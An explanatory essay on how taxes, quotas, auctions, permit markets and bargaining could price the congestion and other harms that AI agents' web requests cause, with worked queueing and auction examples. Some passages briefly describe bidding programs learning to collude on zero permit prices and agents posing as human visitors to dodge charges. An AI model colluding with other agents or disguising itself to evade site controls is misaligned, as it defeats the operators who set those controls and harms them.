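How an agent responds to a number in its prompt can depend heavily on the wording. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models how much to take from a shared resource, with an amount already filled in. The models' answers moved towards the suggested amount, but the same model could follow it closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. The experiment didn't involve prices, but the wording may also affect how agents respond to a price in a prompt. An agent doesn't pay that price itself, so it has no particular reason to use less of the resource unless someone has given it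 a budget or told it what the task is worth.

An operator who receives a bill can set a spending limit, reuse pages the agent has already fetched, run fewer copies or add a random delay. These ordinary software changes work even if the model reasons badly about crowds or neglects its own future losses. The nearest evidence comes from Willis and colleagues, whose simulated users adopted whichever set-up had the highest payoff. In large groups that was heavy use, because it was free. A charge would change the payoffs, and so perhaps which set-ups spread, but they did not test one. Real operators may react faster than users who only copy one another, or not at all if the bill is too small to notice.

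The experiments therefore favour charging operators over relying on agents to respond to a price, but operators can also change their behaviour at the same time. If thousands of them use the same add-on, a small rise in a charge may have no effect until the add-on's author changes a default setting, which changes all their agents at once. A charge that applies only at seven o'clock could move the queue to six. To spread the requests out, the charge would also have to rise at six when a crowd forms then, so that each operator has a reason to choose a different minute.

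## How would a tax on agent activity work?

A tax on requests should equal the harm that one more request causes, and on a shared server most of that harm is delay for other users. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for this delay. The delay rises so steeply with traffic that a fixed tax per request would be too high or too low at most hours of the day.

### The charge for a busy server

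Suppose a server can answer m requests a second on average, and r requests arrive each second. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random moments and take varying times to answer, the average request waits 1/(m − r) seconds, including the time the server spends answering it. The requests that arrive in one second therefore wait r/(m − r) seconds between them. As r grows, this total grows by m/(m − r)² for each extra request. The extra request's own wait accounts for 1/(m − r) of that, and the other users bear the rest:

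m/(m − r)² − 1/(m − r) = r/(m − r)²

The weather site can answer 100 requests a second. Suppose that one waiting request in ten comes from a person whose time is worth $20 an hour, and that delaying the other nine costs nothing. Each second of delay then costs an average of about 0.056 cents per waiting request.

| Requests per second | Own wait | Delay added to others | Right charge per 1,000 requests |
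|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 1.1 cents |
| 80 | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 11 cents |
| 95 | 0.2 s | 3.8 s | $2.11 |

Traffic in the last row is less than twice that in the first, but the charge is 190 times as high. The sender's own wait is a poor guide to the harm. At 95 requests a second, a sender who waits a fifth of a second adds nearly four seconds in total to everyone else's waits.

Suppose the site receives 50 requests a second for twenty hours of the day, 80 for three hours and 95 for one. A flat tax that raised the same money from this traffic would be about 18 cents per 1,000 requests. That is sixteen times the right amount for most of the day and a twelfth of it in the busiest hour. A flat tax also gives nobody a reason to move requests from the busiest hour to a quieter one.

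The table's figures are a starting point, because a charge changes the traffic. If a charge of $2.11 cut busy-hour traffic from 95 requests a second to 90, the added delay would fall to 0.9 seconds and the right charge to 50 cents. The site would have to keep adjusting the charge until it matched the remaining traffic. The formula also depends on how regular the requests are. If every request took the same time to answer, the added delay would be half as long. If thousands of agents started at seven, as in the weather example, the delay would be much longer, because their requests would not arrive at random moments.

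AI companies have the same problem on their own servers, and their pricing partly solves it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Economics for LLM Agents* that two jobs with the same number of tokens can delay other customers by very different amounts, depending on when they arrive and whether the provider has part of the work in its cache. A flat price per token can't reflect this. OpenAI charges half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours, and Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price for text it has already cached. Because these discounts are fixed, they follow congestion only roughly, but they encourage customers to wait or to reuse earlier work.

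An AI company can do this because the people who crowd its servers are its customers. To do the same, a tax authority would have to know the traffic on every website from minute to minute. The site, or the delivery network in front of it, would therefore have to impose any charge that followed the table, perhaps under rules set by the state. A state that wanted a simpler tax would have to base it on a quantity it could measure without monitoring each site.

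### What to count

Faivre and Cen set three conditions for the base of a corrective tax, which is the quantity taxed. It must be verifiable from records, it should be close to the harm, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it. Some candidate bases for agents are closer to the harm than others.

| What the tax counts | Where it follows the harm | Where it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Each one uses server time | The hour, and whether the page is in the cache |
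| Tokens | Long documents that someone must read | Scripts that send requests without using a model |
| Computing power | Electricity use near data centres | Efficient models that send as many requests as before |
| Delegated tasks | Advertisements that no person sees | One task may cause one request or dozens |
| Redundant data | Clutter in a shared database | Useful confirmations and corrections |

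A tax on requests comes closest to matching the harm when a website is slowed down, although the rate has to vary. A tax on tokens would suit the government offices that receive longer and longer filings, because a document's length is a fair guide to the work of reading it. A token tax would work badly for the weather site, because an operator could avoid it by having a short script check a page every minute and call the model only when something changed. The operator would save money and the site would get more requests.

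Computing power has a similar weakness. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe a company that improves its model until it needs half as many operations to write the same 1,000 tokens. A tax on operations would fall by half, although the output hadn't changed. They argue from this that tokens are a steadier measure of the work AI replaces. Requests are also a steadier measure of the burden on websites, since a website gains nothing when the model that visits it becomes more efficient. But for strain on the electricity supply, a lower tax would be right, because the harm has fallen.

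### A fee for each delegated task

Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, proposes a separate fee for lost advertising income, which a congestion charge would not address. Users would pay the fee each time an agent browsed in their place.

In Hasan's model, an advertisement is worth v to an advertiser if a person sees it and nothing if an agent loads it. Advertisers know the share of visits that agents make, a, but cannot tell which visits those are, so competition sets the price of every advertisement at v(1 − a). Users delegate when their gain exceeds their cost, such as the effort of setting up an agent, and ignore the publisher's loss. The company that provides the agent makes a fixed profit on each delegation. Hasan shows that users delegate the right amount when the fee is v minus that profit. The profit is subtracted because it is a benefit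 that users also ignore.

For example, suppose v is 2 cents and the provider makes half a cent of profit on each delegated visit. Delegating gains each user 3 cents before their own costs, which are spread evenly between 0 and 5 cents across users. Without a fee, 60% of users delegate and an advertisement sells for 0.8 cents. The right fee is 1.5 cents, which reduces the share who delegate to 30% and raises the price of an advertisement to 1.4 cents. The combined gain of users, publishers and the provider rises from 2 cents a visit to about 2.2, counting the fee as a transfer.

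This fee should be a flat rate, unlike the charge for a queue, which depends on traffic. Each delegation removes one advertisement that a person would have seen, whatever the time of day. A flat rate also makes the fee much easier to run, if someone can count delegations.

Hasan may overstate the harm by treating the whole of v as a loss to society. Some advertising only moves a sale from one shop to another, so that part of its value to the advertiser is a rival's loss. The loss to society from an unseen advertisement could therefore be well below v, and so could the right fee. The word "lemons", borrowed from the economics of used cars, also overstates how much advertisers' ignorance matters in the model. If advertisers could tell agents from people, they would pay v for each person and nothing for each agent, and publishers as a group would earn exactly as much as before.

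In Hasan's model, a publisher with no other income whose fixed costs equal 60% of its original advertising revenue must close once agents make more than 40% of visits. Charging agents a toll always earns a publisher more in the model than doing nothing or blocking them. This result assumes that the agents' developers will pay any toll up to a limit, and that a site can't charge more for its advertisements after blocking agents. Even with tolls, the last publisher closes once agents' share of visits reaches a critical level.

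The collapse follows almost directly from a further assumption, that no publisher could cover its costs from tolls alone. The model also fixes each publisher's share of traffic, so surviving publishers never gain the readers of those that close. Any point of collapse is also a long way off. If agents browsing for a person make up 0.2% of visitors, as in the data Packer reported, advertising prices fall by 0.2% under the formula.

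### Fees on duplicates and messages

Agents can also harm each other by filling a shared vector database with near-copies. Many agents look up facts in these databases, which find passages by similarity of meaning instead of exact words. The near-copies give other agents worse search results and make them pay more for each search. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest a fee that software would calculate for each submission. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and very low for one that was new and verifiable.

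This is a Pigouvian tax that estimates the harm automatically, and the estimate is its main weakness. If a database lists an office as opening at nine and an agent corrects the time to ten, the correction would look redundant because the two entries are nearly identical, although it may be the most useful entry of the day. An invented fact looks new, so the false reports that wasted the time of curl's maintainers would probably have passed a test for duplicates. He et al., describing the same kind of shared memory, worry about entries of low relevance, which need not be duplicates either. Tomašev et al. accept that some redundancy is useful and that a general version of the fee would need to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem. For now, the fee seems best suited to databases whose owners know that duplicates are the problem.

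Their other proposal is a very small tax on each interaction between agents. They take the idea from the Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions meant to discourage rapid speculative trading. The tax on agents would discourage them from haggling by brute force, polling a service many times a second or probing it for weaknesses. At a hundredth of a cent per message, an agent that exchanged twenty messages to book a table would pay a fifth of a cent. One that sent 30 requests a second, like those in Anthropic's job-queue test, would pay $10.80 an hour.

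A tax this small could remove much useless traffic while hardly affecting ordinary use, because the heaviest senders, like the agents in that test, seem to get so little from each message. But the rate would be the same whether the system was idle or crowded, and operators could reduce their tax by packing several messages into one. Tomašev and colleagues say only that such taxes have risks and downsides. They also describe automatic "circuit breakers" that would raise transaction costs for unusually fast agents when a market became unstable, which is closer to a congestion charge.

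Both proposals assume a controlled marketplace where every agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner. The open web has no such system, so it is unclear whether anyone could count the messages there.

### The token tax is for revenue

The best-known proposal for taxing AI use is meant to raise revenue rather than to price harms. In a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could raise money if AI reduced income from work, which taxes now depend on. They see a place for a tax on tokens, collected like a sales tax when people buy AI services for their own use. They would exempt businesses, because taxing what firms use in production distorts how they produce. For the same reason, they prefer the token tax to a tax on computing hardware, at least while people remain the main consumers of what the economy makes.

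In the tax Irwin and colleagues describe, the AI company would add a percentage of the price of the tokens to the customer's bill, and the money would go to the country where the customer is. The researchers want separate rates for different model families and languages, since the same sentence can contain more tokens in one model or language than in another. Companies could under-report their tokens, and a firm that runs an open model on its own machines would have no bill to tax.

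This tax would work poorly as a congestion charge. If an agent's model reads a 2,000-token page at $3 per million tokens, a 10% tax comes to 0.06 cents at any hour. Using the figures for the weather site, that is about fifty times the harm of a request when the site receives 50 requests a second, but less than a third of the harm when it receives 95. If the operator switched to a model at a tenth of the price, the tax would fall by 90%, even though the site would receive the same request.

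The exemption for business would remove much of the token tax's remaining effect on congestion. A price-comparison company whose agents loaded twenty pages at each of sixty shops would pay nothing, while a person who sent one agent to do the same would pay. The exemption makes sense if the tax is meant to raise revenue without disturbing production, but a corrective tax should discourage production that harms others, and an agent puts the same load on a shop's server whoever owns it. These problems don't count against the token tax as a source of public money, but a government that adopted it would still have to deal with the congestion.

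### Letting bids reveal the price

The money column in the table of charges depends on a guess about what people's time is worth. Ng and colleagues describe a method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, that gets this information from the users themselves. Users report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Each user then pays the amount by which their participation reduces the value the others get.

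Suppose a site has two slots at seven o'clock and three agents each want one. Agent A bids 9 cents, B bids 6 and C bids 4, so A and B win.

- Without A, the slots would go to B and C, who would get 6 + 4 = 10. With A there, B gets 6 and C gets nothing. A pays the difference, 4.
- Without B, A and C would get 9 + 4 = 13. With B there, A gets 9 and C gets nothing. B also pays 4.
- C displaces nobody and pays nothing.

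Each winner pays 4 cents because each keeps C out of a slot that C values at 4 cents. This payment equals the marginal external cost, which nobody had to estimate beforehand. With a third slot, no agent would displace another and all three would pay nothing, so the price automatically falls to zero when demand is low. For any number of identical slots, the price is the highest losing bid. With one slot, the method is a second-price auction.

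The rule also works for places in a queue. Suppose each request takes one second to answer and each agent's bid is what a second of waiting costs it. A goes first and delays B and C by one second each, so A pays 6 + 4 = 10 cents. B delays only C, so B pays 4 cents. These charges cover the same kind of harm that r/(m − r)² measures, but they use the agents' own figures instead of a guess of $20 an hour.

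An agent has no reason to lie about what a slot is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If B bid 5 cents, it would still pay 4, and if it bid 3, it would lose a slot worth 2 cents more to it than the price. If C bid 7, it would win but pay 6 for something worth 4. In the Kelly mechanism, bidders pay what they bid and can gain by bidding less.

That protection covers only one agent acting alone. If A and B persuaded C not to bid, they would both get their slots for nothing, and agents on similar models might all hold back without agreeing to. The method also counts only the harm to those who bid. The cyclist at the weather site doesn't bid, so the site would have to bid on behalf of human visitors. If it bid 5 cents for the cyclist, A and B would each pay 5 cents, but the cyclist would still have to wait.

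An agent can also distort the result by subtracting its expected payment from the value it reports, which counts the payment twice. Ng and colleagues imagine two agents at the entrance to a tunnel that has room for one, with a treasure at the end worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both report those values, the first goes in and pays 90. But if the first expects to pay 90 and so reports only 10, the second wins and pays 10, and the treasure goes to the agent that values it less. An operator would have to make sure that agents reported what a slot was worth to them without subtracting the payment. The guarantee that honest reporting is the best policy is also weaker when agents make many decisions in a row, because it then holds only if the other agents are honest too.

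If only the site knows its costs, getting both sides to report truthfully can also require a subsidy. Suppose a buyer values access at 9 cents and serving the buyer costs the site 4. In one version of the mechanism that Ng and colleagues work through, the buyer pays 4 cents and the site receives 9, which gives both a reason to be truthful, but someone else has to supply the missing 5 cents. An auction of a fixed number of slots is more realistic for the volunteer's site. Operators could set their bids in advance, and the site would only have to sort them.

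### When a rough charge is good enough

Critics of corrective taxes object that nobody can measure the harm precisely, and this is true for agents. But charging no tax amounts to estimating the harm at zero, which is certainly too low wherever there is congestion.

If 1,000 requests each do 1 cent of harm, and their values to their senders are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents, a charge of 1 cent per request stops the 100 least valuable. This prevents 100 cents of harm, while the senders lose 50 cents of value, for a net gain of 50 cents. In this example, a charge that is 50% too low or too high (0.5 or 1.5 cents) still gains 37.5 cents, three-quarters of the maximum. At 2 cents the gain is zero, and above that the senders lose more value than the charge prevents in harm.

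The flat tax on the weather site can be judged in the same way. Assume that traffic responds equally strongly to a charge at every hour and that the harm per request stays at the figures in the table. A flat charge of 18 cents per 1,000 requests then achieves only about a tenth of the gain from a charge that varies by hour. Charging the busy-hour rate of $2.11 all day would be worse than charging nothing. Faivre and Cen accept a uniform rate as a second-best solution where the harm varies from place to place. That seems reasonable for harms that vary by a factor of two or three. For a queue, even two or three rates by time of day would recover much of what a flat rate loses.

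A rough charge can also fail because people find harmful ways to avoid it. If a token tax leads operators to replace an agent that reasons with a script that polls every minute, the site is worse off, even if the government chose the rate well. The same happens if a charge on agents that identify themselves leads them to pose as human visitors. Collecting the tax also costs money, and at 50 requests a second the harm from one request is about a thousandth of a cent, far too little to bill separately. Faivre and Cen would not tax some harms, such as invasions of privacy and discrimination, because putting a price on a violation suggests that it is acceptable if the violator pays.

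Rough pricing is hardest to defend when a server is nearly full. At 94 requests a second, an extra request adds 2.6 seconds of delay, and at 96 it adds 6. A site that thought its load was 94 when it was actually 96 would set its charge at less than half the right level. At 99 requests a second, an extra request adds 99 seconds, and at 100 the queue grows without limit. Near capacity, it may therefore be safer to cap the number of requests than to guess the price that would limit them.

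## When do quotas or tradable permits work better than a tax?

A tax sets the price of a request and lets senders decide how many to send. A quota or permit market fixes the number of requests, and any price follows from that limit. An authority with full information could reach the same result either way, but in practice it has to guess what requests are worth to their senders. If it guesses too low, a tax lets in too many requests, while a fixed limit turns away valuable ones.

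### Rate limits are quotas

Many large services already limit agents by quantity. A rate limit caps the number of requests a server accepts from one sender in a given time, and the server refuses the rest. A crawl delay is the time a site's operator asks bots to wait between visits, and it works only if they comply. The Wikimedia Foundation has told bots on some of its services to wait at least a second between requests and to stop for 15 minutes after a server error.

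Crossref keeps public records of scholarly publications, and its main interface for software receives about a billion requests a month, three times as many as five years earlier. A few users sent such large bursts of requests that others sometimes couldn't get through. Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* (2025) estimates that lower limits would affect about 40 users a week, all of whom could get the same results by sending their requests more slowly. Crossref wanted to spread requests more evenly, not reduce their number. A limit works well here because waiting is only a minor inconvenience for the heavy users, and Crossref doesn't have to put a value on the harm or bill anyone.

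A quota can also partly reflect how much work a request causes. Crossref allows anonymous users five single-record lookups a second but only one search that returns a list, because searches use more computing power (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). Users who give an email address are allowed ten lookups and three searches a second. Some users had spread their requests over several internet addresses, so Crossref now counts requests by email address too. Colleagues who share an email address therefore share its limit.

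A limit on each sender does not cap the total. If each sender makes one request a second, 100 senders use all of the weather site's capacity and 3,000 overwhelm it. The Community Science Institute had this problem when bots together overloaded its server, even though each one kept within the limit. Protecting a server requires a limit on everyone's combined requests, which someone then has to divide among the senders.

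### What an equal limit wastes

Suppose a server can handle ten requests a second and two senders each want all ten places. A flood-warning service gains 5 cents from each request and a hobbyist gains 1 cent. If each gets five places, the requests are worth 30 cents in total. If the flood-warning service gets all ten, they are worth 50 cents. If the hobbyist sold five places to the service at 3 cents each, both would be 10 cents better off than under equal limits.

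The Wikimedia Foundation set low request limits for senders who didn't identify themselves, set higher limits for those who did, and exempted bots that its volunteer communities had approved. Unidentified senders made about a third of the requests to its software interfaces, according to the foundation's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). On the mailing list Wikitech-l (2026), Sohom Datta objected that limits would still hit contributors doing "load-bearing moderation tasks". Exemptions can protect such work, but someone has to decide who deserves one. A market for permits would avoid that decision, but it might favour an AI company over a volunteer who removes vandalism, because the volunteer's work mostly benefits other people and earns no money to bid with.

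Martin Weitzman's *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977) compares how well a market price and equal rations get a good to those who need it most. In its model, the price does better if demand varies more because of differences in need than because of differences in income. Suppose the variance of demand is 6 among people with the same income and 10 in the whole population. Need then accounts for 6 and income for 4, so the price does better. If the variance in the whole population were 15, income would account for 9 and equal rations would do better. The case for equal limits on agents is therefore strongest where the senders' budgets differ far more than the importance of their tasks does.

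### Fix the price or fix the quantity?

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), had already worked out when an authority should set a price and when it should set an amount. Applied to web traffic, the marginal cost of cutting back is the value of the last request that senders give up. It rises as they cut back further, because they drop their least useful requests first. The marginal benefit is the harm that the last dropped request would have done, which falls as the queue gets shorter. The authority has to choose before it knows the marginal cost exactly. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is then

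s(B + C)/(2C²)

where s is the variance of the uncertain marginal cost, C is the slope of the marginal cost, and B is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative. A positive result favours a price and a negative one favours a fixed quantity. With s = 4 and C = 1, a steep benefit slope of B = −3 gives −4, so the authority should fix the quantity. A gentle slope of B = −0.5 gives +1, so it should fix the price.

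Suppose the marginal cost of cutting back is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, which gives a variance of 4. If it is 2 higher, senders will cut back by 2 units less than planned under a tax, but exactly as planned under a fixed quantity. The best reduction is somewhere between the two, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it.

| When cutting back costs 2 more than expected | B = −3 | B = −0.5 |
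|---|---|---|
| Best reduction in the planned cutback | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Reduction under a price | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction under a fixed quantity | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a price | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Loss under a fixed quantity | 0.5 | 1.33 |

The losses are the same when the cost is 2 lower than expected. The price is worse by 4 in the first column and better by 1 in the second, which matches the formula. Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it would be reckless to set a price for flights and rely on it to bring the right number.

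Uncertainty about the harm affects both instruments equally, so it doesn't appear in the formula. The exception is when the harm and the cost of cutting back tend to rise together, which Weitzman shows favours a fixed quantity. This could easily happen at the weather site during a storm, when forecasts are worth more to the agents' owners and more people are waiting at their browsers. A fixed price would then let in the most agents just when they did the most harm.

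### A server near capacity

One more request a second raises the right charge for the weather site by less than a tenth of a cent per 1,000 requests when traffic is at 50 requests a second, and by about 87 cents when it is at 95. Suppose senders drop one request a second for every 10 cents added to the charge. The benefit slope is then much gentler than the cost slope at 50 requests a second, equal to it at about 90, and much steeper at 95. By Weitzman's rule, a site that expects to stay well below 90 should set a price, and one that expects to run above 90 should set a limit. The rule assumes the benefit and cost curves are straight lines, so 90 is a rough estimate.

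The choice between a charge and a quota matters this much only if the site must commit in advance. Weitzman notes that the choice would not arise if an authority could adjust either one continually and everyone responded at once. A server comes much closer to this than an environmental agency does, because it can measure its load every second. The site could publish a schedule of charges that rises with its load, from about 1 cent per 1,000 requests at 50 requests a second to $2.11 at 95. If the requests turn out to be more valuable than expected, more of them arrive and the charge rises with the harm. The site needs to know what waiting costs its visitors, but it doesn't have to guess what a forecast is worth to an agent's owner.

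A charge that varies over time affects only senders who check it before they send and can change their plans. An agent set to run at seven will do so whatever the price. Thousands of similar agents might also all leave when the charge rises and return when it falls. A site operator who varies the price would therefore still want a limit on the number of requests.

### A permit market, step by step

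Under separate quotas, a sender who could easily cut back may hold places that another badly needs. A single limit on the total doesn't have this problem. A version of Weitzman's formula covers separate quotas. In the example with B = −3, a price does better than ten separate quotas by 1.4 if the ten senders' costs vary independently. If their costs all rise and fall together, the quotas do better by 4, as before. Agents that use the same model or add-on are probably closer to the second case.

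Weitzman thought it even better, in theory, to fix the total and let a market divide it, as the economist J. H. Dales had proposed for pollution. At the weather site, for example, two companies might each want to make 40,000 requests between 7:00 and 7:10, one to send morning briefings and the other to plan delivery routes around the rain.

1. The site sets a cap of 90 requests a second, which comes to 54,000 for the ten minutes, and creates one permit for each request.
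2. It allocates the permits, in this case 27,000 to each company.
3. The companies trade. The briefing company can move requests to six o'clock at a cost of 1 cent per 1,000, while moving them would cost the delivery company 10 cents per 1,000. The delivery company buys 13,000 permits at 5 cents per 1,000 and moves nothing.
4. Each company surrenders one permit for every request it makes.
5. A company that is short of permits pays a penalty. This has to be well above the market price, or paying it becomes a cheap way to ignore the cap.

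A server could enforce permits without penalties by refusing any request that came without a permit. Environmental regulators can seldom do this, because they usually count a factory's emissions after the factory has released them.

The second step, allocating the permits, causes the most argument because it decides who gets something valuable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes the methods that emissions regimes use. Under grandfathering, a firm receives permits in proportion to its past emissions. Under benchmarking, it receives an amount based on its output and on how much an efficient firm would emit to produce it. Many regimes give permits away so that firms don't move to places with laxer rules. For agents, grandfathering would give the most permits to whoever had sent the most traffic, and operators who expected this would send more to raise their share. If every operator received an equal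 share, an operator could get more by posing as several. An auction avoids both problems, but operators then have to pay from the first request.

In the example, trading saves the two companies a total of $1.17 a day, which is too little to pay anyone to run the market. A permit market needs either very valuable permits or a great many users, so whether one is worth running depends on what a permit covers.

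### Which server, and which minute?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for a long time. One permit can therefore cover a tonne from a steelworks in Poland or a power station in Spain. The harm from congestion, however, depends on which server agents visit and when. Agents could stay within a worldwide cap on requests and still all visit a weather site at seven. The cap would also stop agents from visiting idle servers.

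To match the harm, each permit would have to apply to a particular server at a particular time. If every minute had its own permit, a single site would need 1,440 markets a day, most with few or no traders. Permits for longer periods would be easier to trade but would match the harm less closely, and permits for the whole day would do nothing about the crowd at seven. Emissions regimes often let firms bank unused permits for later years, which does little harm when a gas builds up slowly. At the weather site, however, agents could save permits from four in the morning and use them at seven, which would bring back the queue.

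Permits work better when the limit on a shared resource is a total over a longer period, such as a day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that shares a fixed amount of credit for an online service, renewed each day. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, so the credit runs out early and even the agents that used little have to stop. Asking operators to hold back doesn't work for long, because those who do lose out to those who don't. With a daily permit for each unit of credit, an agent with an unimportant task could sell its permits to one with an urgent task, and it wouldn't matter what time of day either agent used the credit.

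A government office is a similar case, since filings can usually wait. An office that can read 200 filings a month could issue 200 permits a month and let holders file on any day. But few people would accept a market in the right to claim a benefit. Weitzman's 1977 paper lists legal aid, medical assistance, education and justice among the things that societies often want to distribute by need rather than by willingness to pay. An office could still charge companies that file in bulk, or limit how many claims one agent may file, without making claimants bid against one another.

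Ng and colleagues see no basic way to make powerful AI agents take part in such a market outside platforms built for the purpose. A single service can require permits because it controls who can use it, but a market covering the open web would need the cooperation of a great many sites, or of the few delivery networks that handle their traffic.

### Permits for computing power

The most detailed permit proposal for AI covers computing power, which is easier to pool than requests. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi propose permits for the arithmetic operations that companies use to run their models for customers. They leave out training because they think a cap there would hold back research. They want to save energy and help small companies, which could earn money by operating efficiently and selling the permits they don't need.

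They model a company that gets better results from more operations but pays for each one. If it uses x operations, its loss from poor performance is 1/x^k, where k sets how quickly performance improves, and its running cost is ax. Without permits, the company does best with

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits that it can buy or sell at a price b for each operation, its best choice is

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

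If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the number of operations falls from 10 to 7.07. A company with permits for 10 sells the 2.93 it doesn't use and, by the model's measure, ends up slightly better off than without the scheme.

The price b, however, is an assumption. The number of permits doesn't appear in the formula for x, so a plain tax of 0.01 on each operation would cut use by the same amount. In a real market, the number of permits determines the price. If every company were like this one and had permits for 10 operations, all would want to sell and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to using 10 operations. A price of 0.01 requires a cap of 7.07 operations per company, which leaves no company with spare permits to sell for a gain.

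The proposed allocation makes a firm cap even less likely. Each company would receive permits equal to its operations multiplied by a benchmark for power used per operation and by an assistance factor that the authority can adjust. With a factor of 1, a company as efficient as the benchmark would receive enough permits to cover all its operations, and twice as many if it doubled them. A company that used 20% less power per operation than the benchmark would receive a quarter more permits than it needed, so the more it computed, the more permits it could sell. Basing the allocation on past years would delay this reward but not remove it.

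The scheme is really a tradable efficiency standard. It could reduce the electricity used for each operation, which may be worthwhile, but total computing could keep growing. Bornstein and Bedi criticise older schemes, called credit programmes, for allowing total emissions to rise in the same way. A real cap would fix the number of permits regardless of how much each company computed. Even that would relieve strain on the power supply more than crowding on websites.

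### Two refineries and 15,000 permits

Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries, one of which emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other for the same output. Each makes a profit of 20 cents a litre and can produce up to 100 million litres a day. With no charge for pollution, both produce as much as they can and together emit 302,664 tons a day. A charge of $190 a ton, the assumed harm, brings emissions below 29,000 tons a day. In the third version, an authority fixes the total by auctioning 15,000 permits a day in five lots of 3,000, and the winner of each lot pays the loser's bid.

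Emissions are lowest under the permits only because Ng and colleagues chose a low cap. If a ton does $190 of harm, that cap is too low. After subtracting the harm, the refineries' output is worth about $17.3 million a day under the charge and about $16.6 million under the permits. The permits would give the higher value if a ton did much more than $190 of harm.

The permit price depended heavily on the bidders. When each refinery bid the full amount a lot was worth to it, the authority collected $11.2 million, or about $750 a permit. Ng and colleagues then let two simple learning programs choose the bids.

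| Aim of the bidding programs | Average permit price |
|---|---|
| Own profit | about $100 |
| Shared profit | $0 |
| Own profit and the rival's loss | about $550 |

The programs that shared profits learned to keep the price at zero without exchanging messages. The authority lost all its income, but the cap still held because the authority had only 15,000 permits to give out. A volunteer who mainly wanted to keep a site running could tolerate that result, but not one who needed the money for a larger server. The low prices also show that a permit's price can be a bad measure of its value when there are few bidders. Both learning programs faced only one rival. A market with hundreds of operators would be harder to rig, unless most of them used the same bidding software.

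### Combining a price with a limit

An authority can combine a tax with a quota, usually through a permit market with a price floor and a price ceiling. The authority won't sell permits below the floor, and it sells extra ones to anyone willing to pay the ceiling.

The weather site could offer permits for 90 requests a second, with a floor of 11 cents per 1,000 requests and a ceiling of $2.11, the right charges at loads of 80 and 95 requests a second. On a quiet morning, operators might want only 70 requests a second at the floor price, and the other permits would go unsold. On most mornings the cap would hold, and the price would settle between the floor and the ceiling. During a storm, the price would reach $2.11, and the site would sell permits for up to five more requests a second. Beyond that it would have to refuse requests, because a price ceiling doesn't add server capacity. Emissions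 regimes don't face this problem, since the atmosphere can always take another tonne, though it does harm.

Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions, combines a fee with a limit on quantity. It adds transactions in batches called blocks, which have a target size and a maximum of twice the target. *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls* (Ndiaye, 2024) explains that the minimum fee rises by an eighth after a full block, falls by an eighth after an empty one, and stays the same after a block of the target size. A run of full blocks doubles the fee in about six steps. The fee controls traffic over several blocks, and the maximum protects the network while the fee adjusts. A website could use the same rule without knowing how much requests are worth, but it would still have to choose a sensible target.

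A free quota with a charge for anything above it is simpler, and some hosts have something close to it. Wikimedia lets everyone make a limited number of free requests and directs heavy users to its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise. A person with one agent pays nothing, and the host needs to bill only a few large customers. But the free quota gives operators a reason to split their traffic among several identities, which a charge from the first request would not.

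Reid and colleagues also recommend an emergency measure that slows or pauses all agents when their total use passes a threshold. They would keep the threshold secret so that agents can't plan around it, for example by rushing to use the resource just before the pause. A price has to be public to have any effect, so a site that used both measures would publish its prices but not the threshold.

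## Can websites and agents settle a price between themselves?

An authority that sets a tax or a cap has to estimate how much harm a request does or what it is worth to its sender. Usually the site knows more about the harm and the agent's operator knows more about the value, so the two might agree on a price without an authority. Coase explained in 1960 when such deals work. Websites have been trying a version of them since July 2025, when Cloudflare began to let its customers charge crawlers.

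### What a bargain needs

Coase's best-known example is a cattle-raiser whose herd damages a neighbour's crops. In a passage that Teaching American History reprints, the farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and a larger herd would destroy $3 of it. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for damage, both do better when the farmer accepts, say, $2.50 to leave the land unplanted. If the cattle-raiser owes nothing, the farmer doesn't plant, because growing the crop would cost $10 and only $9 worth would survive. The land goes unplanted under either rule, so the law affects only who pays.

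Galiani's *AI at Your Side* lists the conditions this result depends on: the two sides can talk, a court has clearly assigned the right, and reaching and enforcing a deal costs nothing. The last condition matters a great deal for the weather site. Suppose one company sends all 3,000 requests at seven. Keeping them at seven costs the site and its visitors 50 cents a day, and moving them to six would cost the company 30 cents. If the site may refuse requests, the company won't pay the 50 cents the site would want, so it moves to six. If the company has a right to send requests whenever it likes, the site can pay it 40 cents to move, and both are 10 cents better off.

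Now suppose negotiating costs 25 cents. Moving the requests gains only 20 cents overall, so if the company holds the right, nobody makes the deal and the requests stay at seven. The legal right then affects the queue as well as who pays. With 3,000 separate owners, the total gain is still 20 cents, so each bargain would have to cost less than a hundredth of a cent to be worthwhile.

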